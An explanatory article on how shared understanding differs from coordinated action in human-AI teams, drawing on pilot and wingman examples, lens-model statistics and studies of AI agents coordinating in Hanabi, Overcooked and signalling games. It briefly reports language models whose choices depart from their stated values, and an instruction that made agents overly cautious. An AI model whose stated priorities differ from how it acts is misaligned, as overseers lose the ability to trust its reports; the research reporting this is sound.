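# Shared understanding versus shared action in human-AI teams

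## What do shared understanding and shared action mean in a team of people and machines?

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. Team members who understand their work and one another in the same way often act well together. Most research on human-AI teams starts from the idea that they will, as did the older research on all-human crews from which it grew. But partners can agree about what matters and still take actions that do not fit together. They can also work together smoothly, at least for a while, when they care about different things.

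A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A pilot is flying to attack a radar station with a wingman, an uncrewed aircraft controlled by an AI system. Both prioritize survival over hitting the target and will abandon the attack if they cannot do both. When a missile comes at them, the pilot turns left into a valley, where the hills will hide the aircraft. The wingman turns right, directly away from the launcher. Both turns are sensible ways to survive, and both mean giving up the target. But the pilot is now out of range of the wingman's jammer, which protects both aircraft.

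Not everyone would call a person and a machine a team. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a US expert committee reserves the word for members who depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but by that definition neither is a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued against the word because it may lead users to expect too much. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the human is in control. The committee replies that teammates need not be equal in ability or authority (armed forces have long worked with animals), and that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable.

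### The basic terms

A mental model is the organised knowledge that a person uses to explain and predict a task, a machine or a teammate. The pilot's mental model covers missiles, terrain and the wingman's usual manoeuvres. For an AI system, the term refers to the stored representation that serves the same purpose, such as a table of known launchers or the weights of a neural network. Human mental models are simplified and often partly wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, repeats an example from Donald Norman, who studied how people use machines. People press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to, which works but reflects a poor understanding of the device.

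Researchers usually divide a mental model into a task model and a team model. The task model is knowledge of the work itself, such as the fact that hills block radar. The team model is knowledge of the teammates' roles, abilities and habits, such as that this wingman carries the jammer and turns away from launchers unless the pilot orders otherwise. In the invented case, the pilot had a good task model but an incomplete team model.

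A shared mental model is the overlap or compatibility of teammates' mental models. If the pilot and wingman had both expected the wingman to stay within jamming range during an attack, that expectation would have been part of their shared mental model. Similarity is how alike the models are, while accuracy is how close they are to the truth or to an expert's model, so two teammates can agree and both be wrong. Similarity is sometimes enough. When two aircraft meet head-on, for example, both can turn right or both can turn left. Either rule is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows the same one. The team needs accuracy for facts that no convention can change, such as how tightly an aircraft can turn.

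Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot notices a warning light, takes it to mean a missile launch, and expects the missile to arrive in about fifteen seconds. Situation awareness lasts only as long as the situation, whereas a mental model lasts from one flight to the next. People with good mental models can still lose situation awareness. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401. In December 1972, its crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged, and they flew into the Florida Everglades.

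Common ground is what partners know and know that they share, and they build and repair it in conversation. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) gives the example of two friends who each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. For this to be common ground, each must also believe that the other expects the meeting and that they both see the matter alike. The same applies to the two aircraft. Suppose the pilot correctly predicts that the wingman will go right, and the wingman correctly predicts that the pilot will go left. If neither can count on the other's prediction, each may change course to join the other, and they will still end up apart.

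Clark doubts how much common ground a person can have with a chatbot, which has no biography and belongs to no profession or town. On this view, people talk to a chatbot by pretending it is a real agent of an unusual type. This doubt applies less to a system that records everything it has done with a particular partner, though the partner still has to know what the record contains.

### Crews that coordinate without talking

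Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed the idea of shared mental models in 1993 as a way to study how teams train. Cannon-Bowers and Salas worked at a US Navy training centre in Orlando and were interested in crews that had to act fast on incomplete or conflicting information. Earlier research on teams had concentrated on what observers could easily record, such as communication. The idea of shared mental models was meant to explain how some of the best coordination happens with very little talk.

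According to Stout and colleagues, members who draw on the same knowledge form accurate expectations of what the task will demand and what each of them will need. Each can then act before anyone asks, and the crew does not have to stop to discuss strategy. Lim and Klein (2006) likewise say that shared knowledge helps when time is short and members have little chance to talk.

In the 1993 account, each team member can hold up to four mental models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates as individuals, and how the team interacts (who does what and who talks to whom). Later work mostly combines these into a task model and a team model. A flight-simulator experiment in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) distinguished the two empirically and linked both to performance.

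Even in this early work, teammates could have a shared understanding without all knowing the same things. Stout and colleagues describe a fighter crewed by a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but should know when the radar scope fails to show a crucial piece of flight information, so that the pilot can pass it to the flight officer.

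Training designers took up the account early, before there was much evidence for it. Duncan, Burns and colleagues, in *Enhancing Team Performance in Tactical Environments*, present a trainer for tactical teams based on the premise that a team must change how it structures and uses knowledge to perform better. Stout and colleagues conceded that very few studies had measured shared mental models, and a decade later Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating the Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination in Teams*, was still setting out to test the "oft-noted hypothesis" that such models lead teams to coordinate without talking.

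### From goals to timing

The 1993 explanation moves quickly from common knowledge to good coordination. A good deal lies between the two, and the pilot and the wingman could part company at any of these steps:

1. Goals: what the team is trying to bring about. Here, to destroy the radar station and return.
2. Priorities: what gives way when goals compete. Both partners rank survival first, but ranking is only part of it. A pilot who will accept a 1% risk of being shot down and a wingman with a limit of 10% have the same ranking and different weights.
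3. Reading of the situation: where the missile came from, how long they have, whether there is a second launcher.
4. Choice of action: the course for the team as a whole, such as splitting up or going down into the valley together.
5. Division of labour: who jams, who watches for the next launch.
6. Timing: the jammer has to be on before the pilot's turn exposes the aircraft, and a few seconds' delay may waste it.

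Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, propose a similar sequence for people and AI systems alike. The members' views of the world contribute to a team understanding, which leads to a plan, an allocation of functions, and finally each member's own action. They draw the sequence as a loop because action changes the world and brings in new information. For example, the pilot's turn into the valley may reveal the second launcher.

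Timing is a separate problem that agreement in advance can only partly solve. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. The pianists have to coordinate content by settling on the same duet, and process by matching their entrances, tempo and loudness. To coordinate process, they must update their common ground moment by moment. Similarly, a briefing before take-off can settle what a team will do, but not the exact timing of every action.

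With the steps laid out, it is possible to say more exactly what "agreeing" covers. Priority agreement means that teammates hold the same goals and rank or weight the same considerations alike; it is agreement about what matters. Action agreement means that teammates choose the same course for the team when someone asks them separately; it is agreement about what to do. Compatible action means that the teammates' own actions fit together in content and timing, whether or not they are the same action. (Team process is the broader term for what members do together while working, such as communicating, backing each other up and coordinating, as distinct from the result.)

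Compatible actions need not be the same, and teammates should often do different things. If the pilot and the wingman had planned to split up so that one missile could not chase both, it would have been correct for one to turn left and the other right. If both had turned left into a narrow valley at the same instant, they might have collided. Discussing the search for survivors after a Florida apartment building collapsed in 2021, the National Academies committee makes the related point that a dog or a drone can be an important member of the rescue team without searching as a human would.

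Compatible action does not require action agreement either. A wingman that follows the pilot down acts compatibly even if it calculates that staying high is better.

Some researchers apply this thinking to understanding as well. In the "distributed" view of situation awareness, which Gao and colleagues largely adopt, teammates have their own subtasks and need views of the situation that are compatible rather than shared. Only the information they exchange has to make sense to both. This suits human-AI teams, because people and machines perceive the world through very different equipment. But compatibility is harder to define than sameness. Strauss (2022) finds that imprecise definition has hindered the idea's development, and tries to fix this with a computer simulation that links compatible mental representations to the actions individuals choose.

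### Four combinations

Priority agreement and compatible action can each be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Actions fit together | Actions clash |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities agree | Both put survival first. The pilot drops into the valley and the wingman follows, jamming all the way. | Both put survival first. The pilot goes left, the wingman goes right, and the pilot loses the jammer. |
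| Priorities differ | The pilot puts survival first; the wingman's settings put the target first. The valley is the safest route and also leads to the target, so they fly down it together. | The pilot puts survival first; the wingman's settings put the target first. The valley leads away from the target. The pilot takes it and the wingman flies on alone. |

The two cells in the bottom row have the same partners and differ only in the direction of the valley. Someone who had watched the partners fly together only where the safe route was also the route to the target would have had good reason to think they shared priorities, and could not have told from the flying alone that they did not.

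Actions that fit together can still go badly. The pilot and wingman might fly down the valley in perfect order towards a second launcher that neither knew about. Their priorities match and their actions fit together, but their picture of the situation is inaccurate.

### What it can mean for a machine to understand

Describing what the wingman "puts first" raises the question of whether a program can have priorities, or understand anything. Research on human-AI teams mostly uses an operational definition, in which a system understands something to the extent that it represents it and uses the representation to act appropriately. In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) trace this definition to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who saw understanding as a relation between a system, knowledge and a set of tasks. A wingman may therefore understand missiles but not formation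 flying.

By this standard, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, almost any AI system has a task model, since some part of it represents the world it works on, explicitly or implicitly. But a system built for one job generally lacks a team model, because it makes no inferences about the people who use it. The wingman that turned right may have modeled the missile very well without modeling the pilot at all. Systems also differ in how easily researchers can inspect their models. A program built on logical statements might contain entries for the pilot's goal and workload, and a rule against giving an overloaded teammate new tasks, all of which a researcher can print out. A neural network's weights are much harder to interpret, so researchers have to infer much of what the network represents from its behavior.

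The philosopher John Searle objected to this way of speaking. He argued that a computer is always in the position of a person locked in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the symbols, without knowing what any of them mean. The operational sense sets this objection aside without refuting it, which seems reasonable for teamwork. Whether the wingman will stay within jamming range depends on what it represents and does, and Searle's argument has no bearing on that.

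In practice, a system can pass a test without having the ability the testers meant to measure. Blaha and colleagues point to image classifiers that change their answer when someone adds a little noise to the picture. They conclude that understanding comes in degrees and changes with experience, and that no single test can establish it, so testers should keep varying the problem to find where the system fails. They also hold that only questions in natural language can do this properly, which seems too strong. Changing the scenario in a flight simulator also tests a wingman well, and a system's statements about its priorities may not match its behavior.

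The 2022 review assumed that an AI system could not easily fill in a rating scale or answer interview questions. Language models now do both easily, but it is hard to tell whether their answers are related to what drives their actions.

The phrase "shared mental model" is open to objection when one of the models is a program, because a person's memory and a program's code can't be compared directly to get a single measure of similarity. Researchers can instead put the same questions to both and compare the answers. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues defined sharing this way in 2010 so that the definition would cover both people and software. By this definition, a shared mental model is a relation between teammates. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues gave several robots a common model and had them work with people in a virtual task, but did not elicit the people's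 own models. The robots shared a model with one another, but Gervits and colleagues left it to later work to find out whether they also shared one with their human partners.

The answer also depends on which questions are asked and how they are scored. The 2022 review lists six metrics, including the proportion of questions that two teammates answer alike and the degree to which at least one member knows each important fact. If a machine's behaviour is fixed, there is one correct set of expectations about it, which the human has to learn, so similarity becomes a matter of accuracy. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk therefore want any standard for such teams to specify how much knowledge the members should share, which knowledge, and among whom. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues add in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* that some parts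 of a model matter more than others, depending on the circumstances. A pilot and a wingman might give the same answer to 99 questions out of 100 but disagree on whether the wingman stays close when someone fires a missile.

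## How can partners agree on what matters and still choose different actions?

Partners can rank every consideration in the same order and still choose differently when the options are close. Suppose the pilot and the wingman need a route home. Both care most about threat, then fuel, then time. The pilot weights the three at .50, .30 and .20, and the wingman at .45, .35 and .20. Route A stays well clear of the known launchers but burns a lot of fuel, while route B uses less fuel but passes closer to them. The partners agree on each route's scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher for less threat, less fuel burned and less time.

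| | Threat | Fuel | Time | Pilot's total | Wingman's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | .90 | .20 | .50 | .610 | .575 |
| Route B | .50 | .80 | .55 | .600 | .615 |

The pilot's total for route A is (.50 × .90) + (.30 × .20) + (.20 × .50) = .61, just above the .60 for route B, so the pilot picks A. The wingman uses slightly different weights, gets .575 for A and .615 for B, and picks B. The two sets of weights correlate at about .95, and both partners would rank threat, fuel and time in the same order on a questionnaire.

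A small difference in weights can lead partners to choose differently when two options score almost the same. The wingman gives threat .05 less weight than the pilot does, and A leads on threat by .40, so A loses .02. The wingman gives fuel .05 more weight, and B leads on fuel by .60, so B gains .03. Together these shift the comparison by .05 towards B, which is more than the pilot's .01 margin for A. If route B scored only .50 on fuel, A would be the clearer winner and both would choose it, the pilot by .10 and the wingman by .065.

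Such disagreements do harm when each partner acts on its own choice, because the pilot then flies home without a jammer. Either route would do if both aircraft took it, since route B is only .01 worse by the pilot's own weights. Near-ties may also be more common than they sound, because partners tend to discard the obviously bad options first.

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dispute over phishing emails. A person and an AI system may both add up the warning signs but give spelling errors different weights. They could then disagree about a badly spelled email from a genuine address, even though they use the same method and want the same thing.

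### Judges who don't follow their own policy

The pilot in this example applied the weights exactly. Real people are less consistent, and the psychologist Kenneth Hammond studied the consequences using Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a judge combines a set of cues, such as an aircraft's range and speed, into a judgment. Researchers collect judgments on many cases and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce them. Those weights describe the judge's policy. The judge's consistency, R, is the correlation between the actual judgments and those the policy predicts.

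An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 gives the agreement between two such judges. To derive it, take two judges who rate the same cases, and rescale each judge's ratings to have a variance of 1. Regression splits each rating Y into a part P that the cues predict and a residual E:

Y₁ = P₁ + E₁ and Y₂ = P₂ + E₂

The variance of P₁ is R₁², which leaves 1 − R₁² for E₁, and likewise for the second judge. Because the ratings have a variance of 1, the correlation r between them equals their covariance, which has four parts: P₁ with P₂, P₁ with E₂, E₁ with P₂, and E₁ with E₂. The two mixed parts are zero, because regression leaves residuals that do not correlate with the cues, and each P is just a weighted sum of the cues. Two parts remain:

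r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

G is the correlation between the two predicted parts, so it measures how similar the policies are. C is the correlation between the residuals. Suppose the policies are identical (G = 1), the residuals are unrelated (C = 0), and each judge has a consistency of .8. Agreement is then 1 × .8 × .8 = .64. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and each judge divides the cases into a more dangerous half and a less dangerous half, they will put only about 72% of cases in the same half.

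In some kinds of work, people's judgments are less consistent than .8. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a hiring study in which 16 managers of insurance agencies each judged 200 profiles with 66 cues. The managers' consistency ranged from .45 to .70. If two managers had identical policies and unrelated residuals, their agreement would be only .49 if both were at the top of that range and .20 if both were at the bottom.

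A judge can be consistent and still have a low R. A pilot who worries about fuel only in bad weather follows a consistent rule, but a simple weighted sum can't fully capture it. If the wingman reacts to the same combination, C is positive and agreement rises. In the example above, a C of .5 would raise agreement from .64 to .82. A neural network can also have an R below 1 even if it gives the same answer every time it sees the same case. To tell erratic judgment from a complicated policy, researchers have to present some cases twice, as Roose and Doherty did with 25 of 175 profiles in a study of university salaries.

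A perfectly consistent machine does not solve the problem for the team either. If the wingman's consistency (R) is 1 and the pilot's is still .8, their agreement is .80 even when their policies are identical.

Hammond proposed in 1965 that people with no conflict of interest could still come into conflict because they thought differently about a problem. He called this cognitive conflict and designed a two-stage experiment to produce it. Wharton (1966), in *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict*, describes Leon Rappoport's version of the task. Each card gave a town's levels of racial integration in education, housing and jobs, and the participant estimated the town's general level on a nine-point scale. In one set of cards, jobs correlated at .91 with the right answer, housing at −.16 and education at .01, so people learned to rely on jobs.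 In Hammond's design, a partner trains separately to rely on a different cue.

In the second stage, the two people meet, unaware that their training differed, and work through new cases together. For each case, they write down a private judgment, discuss it until they reach a joint answer, write a second private judgment, and then see the correct answer. Neither gains anything by refusing to compromise. Comparing their first private judgments shows how much they disagree, and regression shows how much of that disagreement comes from policy.

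Berndt Brehmer, who ran a long series of these experiments, found that the partners' policies became more alike. Their judgments still differed almost as much as before, because each person's judgments became less consistent. People gave up their old weights faster than they took up new ones. The two changes can cancel out. In an invented example, if policy similarity rises from .50 to .90 while each person's consistency falls from .90 to .67, agreement stays at about .40. Brehmer also found less agreement when the cues predicted the right answer poorly, again because people became less consistent rather than because their policies moved apart.

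A joint answer is weak evidence that two people have come to think alike. Wharton paired each of 60 students with a confederate who disagreed by two, three or four points on 12 of 20 cards. How far the pairs compromised depended on the size of the gap and on whether the confederate repeated the dissenting judgment or dropped it.

Hammond and Janet Grassia later used the term "false disagreement" for people who agree in principle but differ in practice. Such disagreement can do lasting harm. Brehmer argued in 1976 that when people can't find a pattern in a partner's disagreements, they tend to suspect hidden motives. Matthews and colleagues expect something similar when people think of an AI system as a teammate rather than a tool, though they call their theory preliminary. For example, a pilot who sees an AI wingman as a teammate may interpret an erratic choice as a lack of support.

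People can also be wrong about how they weigh different issues. After a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, negotiators from both sides re-enacted the talks for Balke, Hammond and Meyer. They rated 25 possible contracts that varied on four issues, including the wage increase and the number of strikers to recall. The weights they reported were not very close to those implied by their ratings. In the salary study, regression weights predicted later decisions better than stated weights did for all 40 judges. Two partners may therefore state the same priorities but apply different ones. This also happens with language models whose choices depart from their stated values.

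### Several equally good answers

Partners with identical priorities can fail to coordinate even when both apply them perfectly. For example, a searcher on foot and a drone are looking for a missing hiker, and each can cover only one site before dark, either the ridge or the river. They have no radio contact, and they gain only if they split up.

| | Drone goes to the ridge | Drone goes to the river |
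|---|---|---|
| Searcher goes to the ridge | 0 | 1 |
| Searcher goes to the river | 1 | 0 |

Both partners receive the same payoff, know the whole table, and know that the other knows it. But the table contains two perfect solutions and no reason to prefer either. If each partner flips a coin, they go to different sites half the time. Reasoning alike can make things worse, because if both think the ridge is the likelier place to find a hiker, both go there and score 0. A convention that the drone takes the higher site would solve the problem, and so would the opposite convention.

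Partners who play many rounds can arrive at a convention by chance and then keep whichever roles first worked. If they choose roles by coin flip, they waste one round on average. Zero-shot coordination is the harder problem of working with a new partner without any practice together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn 1 point if their choices match. Picking at random earns 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both strangers should pull it because it is the only one that stands out. Picking at random among the other nine would earn about 0.11 points on average.

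Agents that train only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, never learn to choose the .9 lever. During training they can settle on one of the other nine levers and collect the full point every time. An agent trained separately settles on a different one.

Hu and colleagues showed the same failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players give one another a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The researchers separately trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with one another, although all had the same rules and reward. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took that hint to mean "play your second card".

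Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours differently for each partner during training, so a private code tied to a particular colour stops working. This raised the score of separately trained agents playing together to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

The researchers then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of identical design, so its score with similar agents poorly predicted its score with people.

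Overcooked, the other standard test, poses the problem through movement instead of hints. Chefs in one kitchen gather ingredients into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it (*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, 2025). Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced the research version in 2019. They found that self-play agents did much worse with people than with themselves, and that training with a model of human play helped. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) cites that work in concluding that self-play does not solve coordination with people. It also provides simulated human partners for Hanabi, built from more than 100,000 human games.

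Newer agents do better with unfamiliar partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an Overcooked agent that identifies its partner's type and adjusts during the game. The method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) outscored earlier ones with simulated human partners. But in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), human-AI pairs still generally scored lower than AI-AI pairs, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game. The paper also counts the two chefs' collisions per delivery, a direct measure of actions that do not fit together.

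Language models have an advantage in these games because they were trained on a lot of text about how people play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them at Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each model achieved when paired with itself. This is much better than the collapse Hu and colleagues saw. But Hanabi depends heavily on unwritten rules. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), hints have a conventional meaning beyond their literal content, so "this card is blue" may also mean "play it now". Two models can know the same conventions and still disagree about which one applies.

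Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, isolate this problem in a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal at no loss of points by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. Either player can drop out for 1 point or less. If Bob is going to guess from the light, signalling is better than removing the wall only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read the signal as she means it.

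The models were far too confident. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In one failed game, each model's written reasoning treated its own code as the natural one. Mixed pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5. Some agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal it saw. Most of these models date from late 2025, and results for newer ones are mixed. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

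Hayler and colleagues added a short rule to every agent's instructions, telling it to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. With this rule, the agents consistently removed the wall. Failures became less frequent in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The rule also made agents too cautious. They kept taking the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

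### Different information, abilities and thresholds

Partners with the same priorities may also choose different actions when they have different information. Suppose a guard and an AI system are watching a gate. Both estimate a 10% chance that a visitor is dangerous, and both follow the rule of stopping anyone above 25%. Then the system's sensor detects a sign of aggression that is five times as likely in a dangerous visitor as in a harmless one. This raises the system's odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. The system would now stop the visitor, but the guard, whose estimate is still 10%, would not.

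Passing on the sensor reading may not be enough to make partners choose the same action. Matthews and colleagues had people judge whether a figure was a threat, using some cues they could see and others a human or AI partner reported from sensors. People used the cues fairly rationally overall, but they gave some reported cues, including aggression, less weight than visible ones. If the guard treats the sensor reading as only twice as likely with a dangerous visitor as with a harmless one, the probability that the visitor is dangerous rises to just 18%, and the guard lets the visitor through.

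Partners who share a goal may also choose different actions because their abilities differ. Suppose a medic and a drone share the goal of reaching an injured climber as soon as possible, and the drone will light the scene while the medic works. The drone can fly there in 5 minutes and has a 30-minute battery, while the medic needs 40 minutes by road. If both leave immediately, the drone's battery runs out 10 minutes before the medic arrives. If the drone waits 35 minutes, they arrive together and the drone can light the scene for 25 minutes.

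Partners with the same information can still act differently if they have different thresholds for acting. Suppose the pilot and the wingman both put the chance that a radar contact is a missile at 30%. Both think that ignoring a real missile is worse than turning for no reason, but the pilot thinks it is four times as bad and the wingman thinks it is one and a half times as bad. The pilot should turn at any probability above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the wingman above 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, so at 30% the pilot turns and the wingman flies straight on.

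The lens-model equation can miss a related problem because correlations don't measure bias, as Doherty and colleagues note. If the wingman's danger ratings are always two points higher than the pilot's, the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly. But if both follow a rule to turn back at 7, the wingman will turn back when the pilot's rating is only 5.

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that when people intend to do something together, their sub-plans for how to do it must mesh. Sub-plans mesh if there is some way of doing the thing together that carries out all of them. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it entirely red and the other entirely blue, their sub-plans do not mesh. Like compatible actions, sub-plans that mesh need not be the same. One person can plan to scrape while the other paints.

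The medic and the drone shared a goal and a ranking of what mattered, but their sub-plans for timing did not mesh. Bratman also requires each partner to intend that the sub-plans mesh, and so to be ready to adjust their own. A drone that just flies to the climber as fast as it can has no such intention, even in the operational sense that can apply to machines.

### The same action for different reasons

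In Bratman's account, partners can act together for different reasons. One person may want to paint the house to change its colour and the other to get rid of mildew. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about law and politics, using the term "incompletely theorized agreements". People can agree to protect an endangered species without settling which reason for doing so is right. Some may think humans have duties to nature, some may worry about the ecosystem, and some may hope that the species will yield a medicine.

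In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described "boundary objects", which help groups with different aims cooperate because the objects are flexible in some respects and fixed in others. Their main case was a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of the state's wildlife, trappers wanted payment, and the director wanted data for his theories about evolution. Standard forms for recording where and when a collector had found each animal let them work together. A shared map could do the same for a person and an AI system with different priorities, if it showed what each needed to know about the other's movements.

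Such agreements are most secure when one course of action is best by every measure any partner cares about. They can fail as soon as that is no longer true, as with the pilot and the wingman when the safe valley led away from the target.

Suppose the pilot judges routes only by threat and the wingman only by fuel. If threat and fuel scores correlate at .8 across the available routes, then G, the lens model's term for the correlation between the two policies, is also .8, and the partners will usually seem to think alike. If the enemy then moves its launchers so that threat and fuel no longer correlate, G falls to zero, although neither partner has changed its priorities. Brehmer found in 1975 that when cues correlated with one another, people agreed more in their judgments even though they did less to bring their policies together.

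An agreement can last longer if the partners settle on a plan. Bratman holds that intentions have some stability of their own, so people do not reopen a sensible plan every time one of their reasons weakens. A route planner that recalculates every second lacks this stability unless its designers add it. The judges Sunstein describes can also decide one case without committing themselves on the next, but a team in a changing situation faces its next decision very soon.

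### What complete agreement would fix

Many of these differences in action would disappear if the partners had the same beliefs, exactly the same weights and the same decision rule, and applied them without error. The pilot and the wingman would choose the same route home and turn at the same probability of a missile. The guard and the gate system would stop the same visitors. One could therefore argue that none of these partners really agreed.

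This is right to a point, but it requires much more than agreement about what matters. Partners must also keep their beliefs the same while they work. Once the searcher and the drone separate, each sees things the other does not, so their beliefs will diverge unless they communicate constantly.

Complete agreement does not solve the search game either. Two partners with identical beliefs, values and rules will both go to the ridge or both go to the river, unless their shared rule includes random choice or assigns them different roles. Copies of one language model come close to this kind of agreement in practice, but they do not automatically coordinate. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing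 from the light.

A defender of the reply could count conventions and roles as part of the decision rule. The searcher and the drone would then succeed, but only because the rule now includes an agreement about who does what, which they could not have derived from their shared goal of finding the hiker.

Complete agreement may not be the best aim when one partner makes mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues analyse an assistant that shortlists options for a person to choose from, when both make some errors. They prove that a person can sometimes do better with an assistant whose preferences differ from the person's. For example, suppose three routes are worth 10, 8 and 1 to a driver, who confuses the best two 40% of the time but always recognises the worst. An assistant that shares the driver's ranking offers the best two, and the driver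 gets 9.2 on average. An assistant that wrongly ranks the worst route second offers the best and the worst, and the driver gets 10 every time.

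## How is agreement about what matters measured, and how is agreement about what to do?

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. They usually begin with a task analysis, in which experts help them list the main elements of the job. They then question each team member separately about those elements, work out how each member connects them, and calculate how much the members' models overlap. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, compared 23 studies of this kind. About half did not try to find out how members connected the elements, and the choice of method affected how strongly shared mental models seemed to predict teamwork.

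### From ratings to a score

In a hypothetical fighter crew of a pilot and a radar officer, a task analysis identifies five concepts: missile warnings, jamming, terrain, fuel and speed. Each crew member rates how closely related every pair of concepts is, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related). Five concepts make 10 pairs, but 20 would make 190, so studies that use paired ratings have to keep the list short.

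| Pair | Pilot | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings–jamming | 7 | 7 |
| Warnings–terrain | 6 | 5 |
| Warnings–fuel | 2 | 3 |
| Warnings–speed | 4 | 5 |
| Jamming–terrain | 3 | 4 |
| Jamming–fuel | 1 | 1 |
| Jamming–speed | 2 | 2 |
| Terrain–fuel | 5 | 4 |
| Terrain–speed | 3 | 3 |
| Fuel–speed | 6 | 6 |

The simplest way to compare the two columns is to correlate them, which gives .93. Researchers call this a QAP correlation, after the quadratic assignment procedure that tests it. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because ratings that involve the same concept are not independent. The procedure instead shuffles the concept labels in one person's ratings many times and counts how often the shuffled ratings correlate as highly with the other person's as the real ones do.

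A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network of concepts. According to *JPathfinder 1.0*, the manual for one version, the links connect concepts the person sees as closely related. The program first converts ratings to distances, so a rating of 7 becomes a distance of 1 and a rating of 1 becomes a distance of 7. With the usual settings, it then removes the direct link between two concepts if an indirect path between them consists entirely of shorter steps. For the pilot, warnings and speed are 4 apart. The path from warnings through terrain and fuel to speed has steps of 2, 3 and 2, all shorter than 4, so the program removes the direct link.

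Four links remain for each person. Both networks connect warnings with jamming, warnings with terrain, and fuel with speed. The pilot's fourth link is between terrain and fuel, and the officer's is between warnings and speed. Pathfinder Networks' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the similarity of two networks as the number of links they have in common, divided by the number of links found in either:

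S = common links / (links in network 1 + links in network 2 − common links) = 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = .60

Many studies report an older index, closeness or C, which compares the networks one concept at a time. In the pilot's network terrain has two neighbours, warnings and fuel. In the officer's it has only warnings. They share one neighbour out of two, so terrain scores .50. Fuel and speed also score .50, warnings score .67 and jamming scores 1, and the average is C = .63. (Confusingly, Pathfinder Networks also uses the letter C for the number of common links.)

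The crew's ratings never differ by more than one point and their correlation is .93, yet the network similarity is only .60. Pathfinder discards most of the ratings, so a one-point difference can determine whether a link is kept. The networks also contain so few links that chance can affect their similarity. Two people who each picked four of the ten possible links at random would have three or more in common about 12% of the time.

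Correlations also miss constant differences, such as the two points by which the wingman's danger ratings always exceeded the pilot's. *Adaptive Team Performance* therefore adds the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences and equals 0 when the ratings are identical. If one person rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, the distance is √(16 + 16 + 16), or about 6.9.

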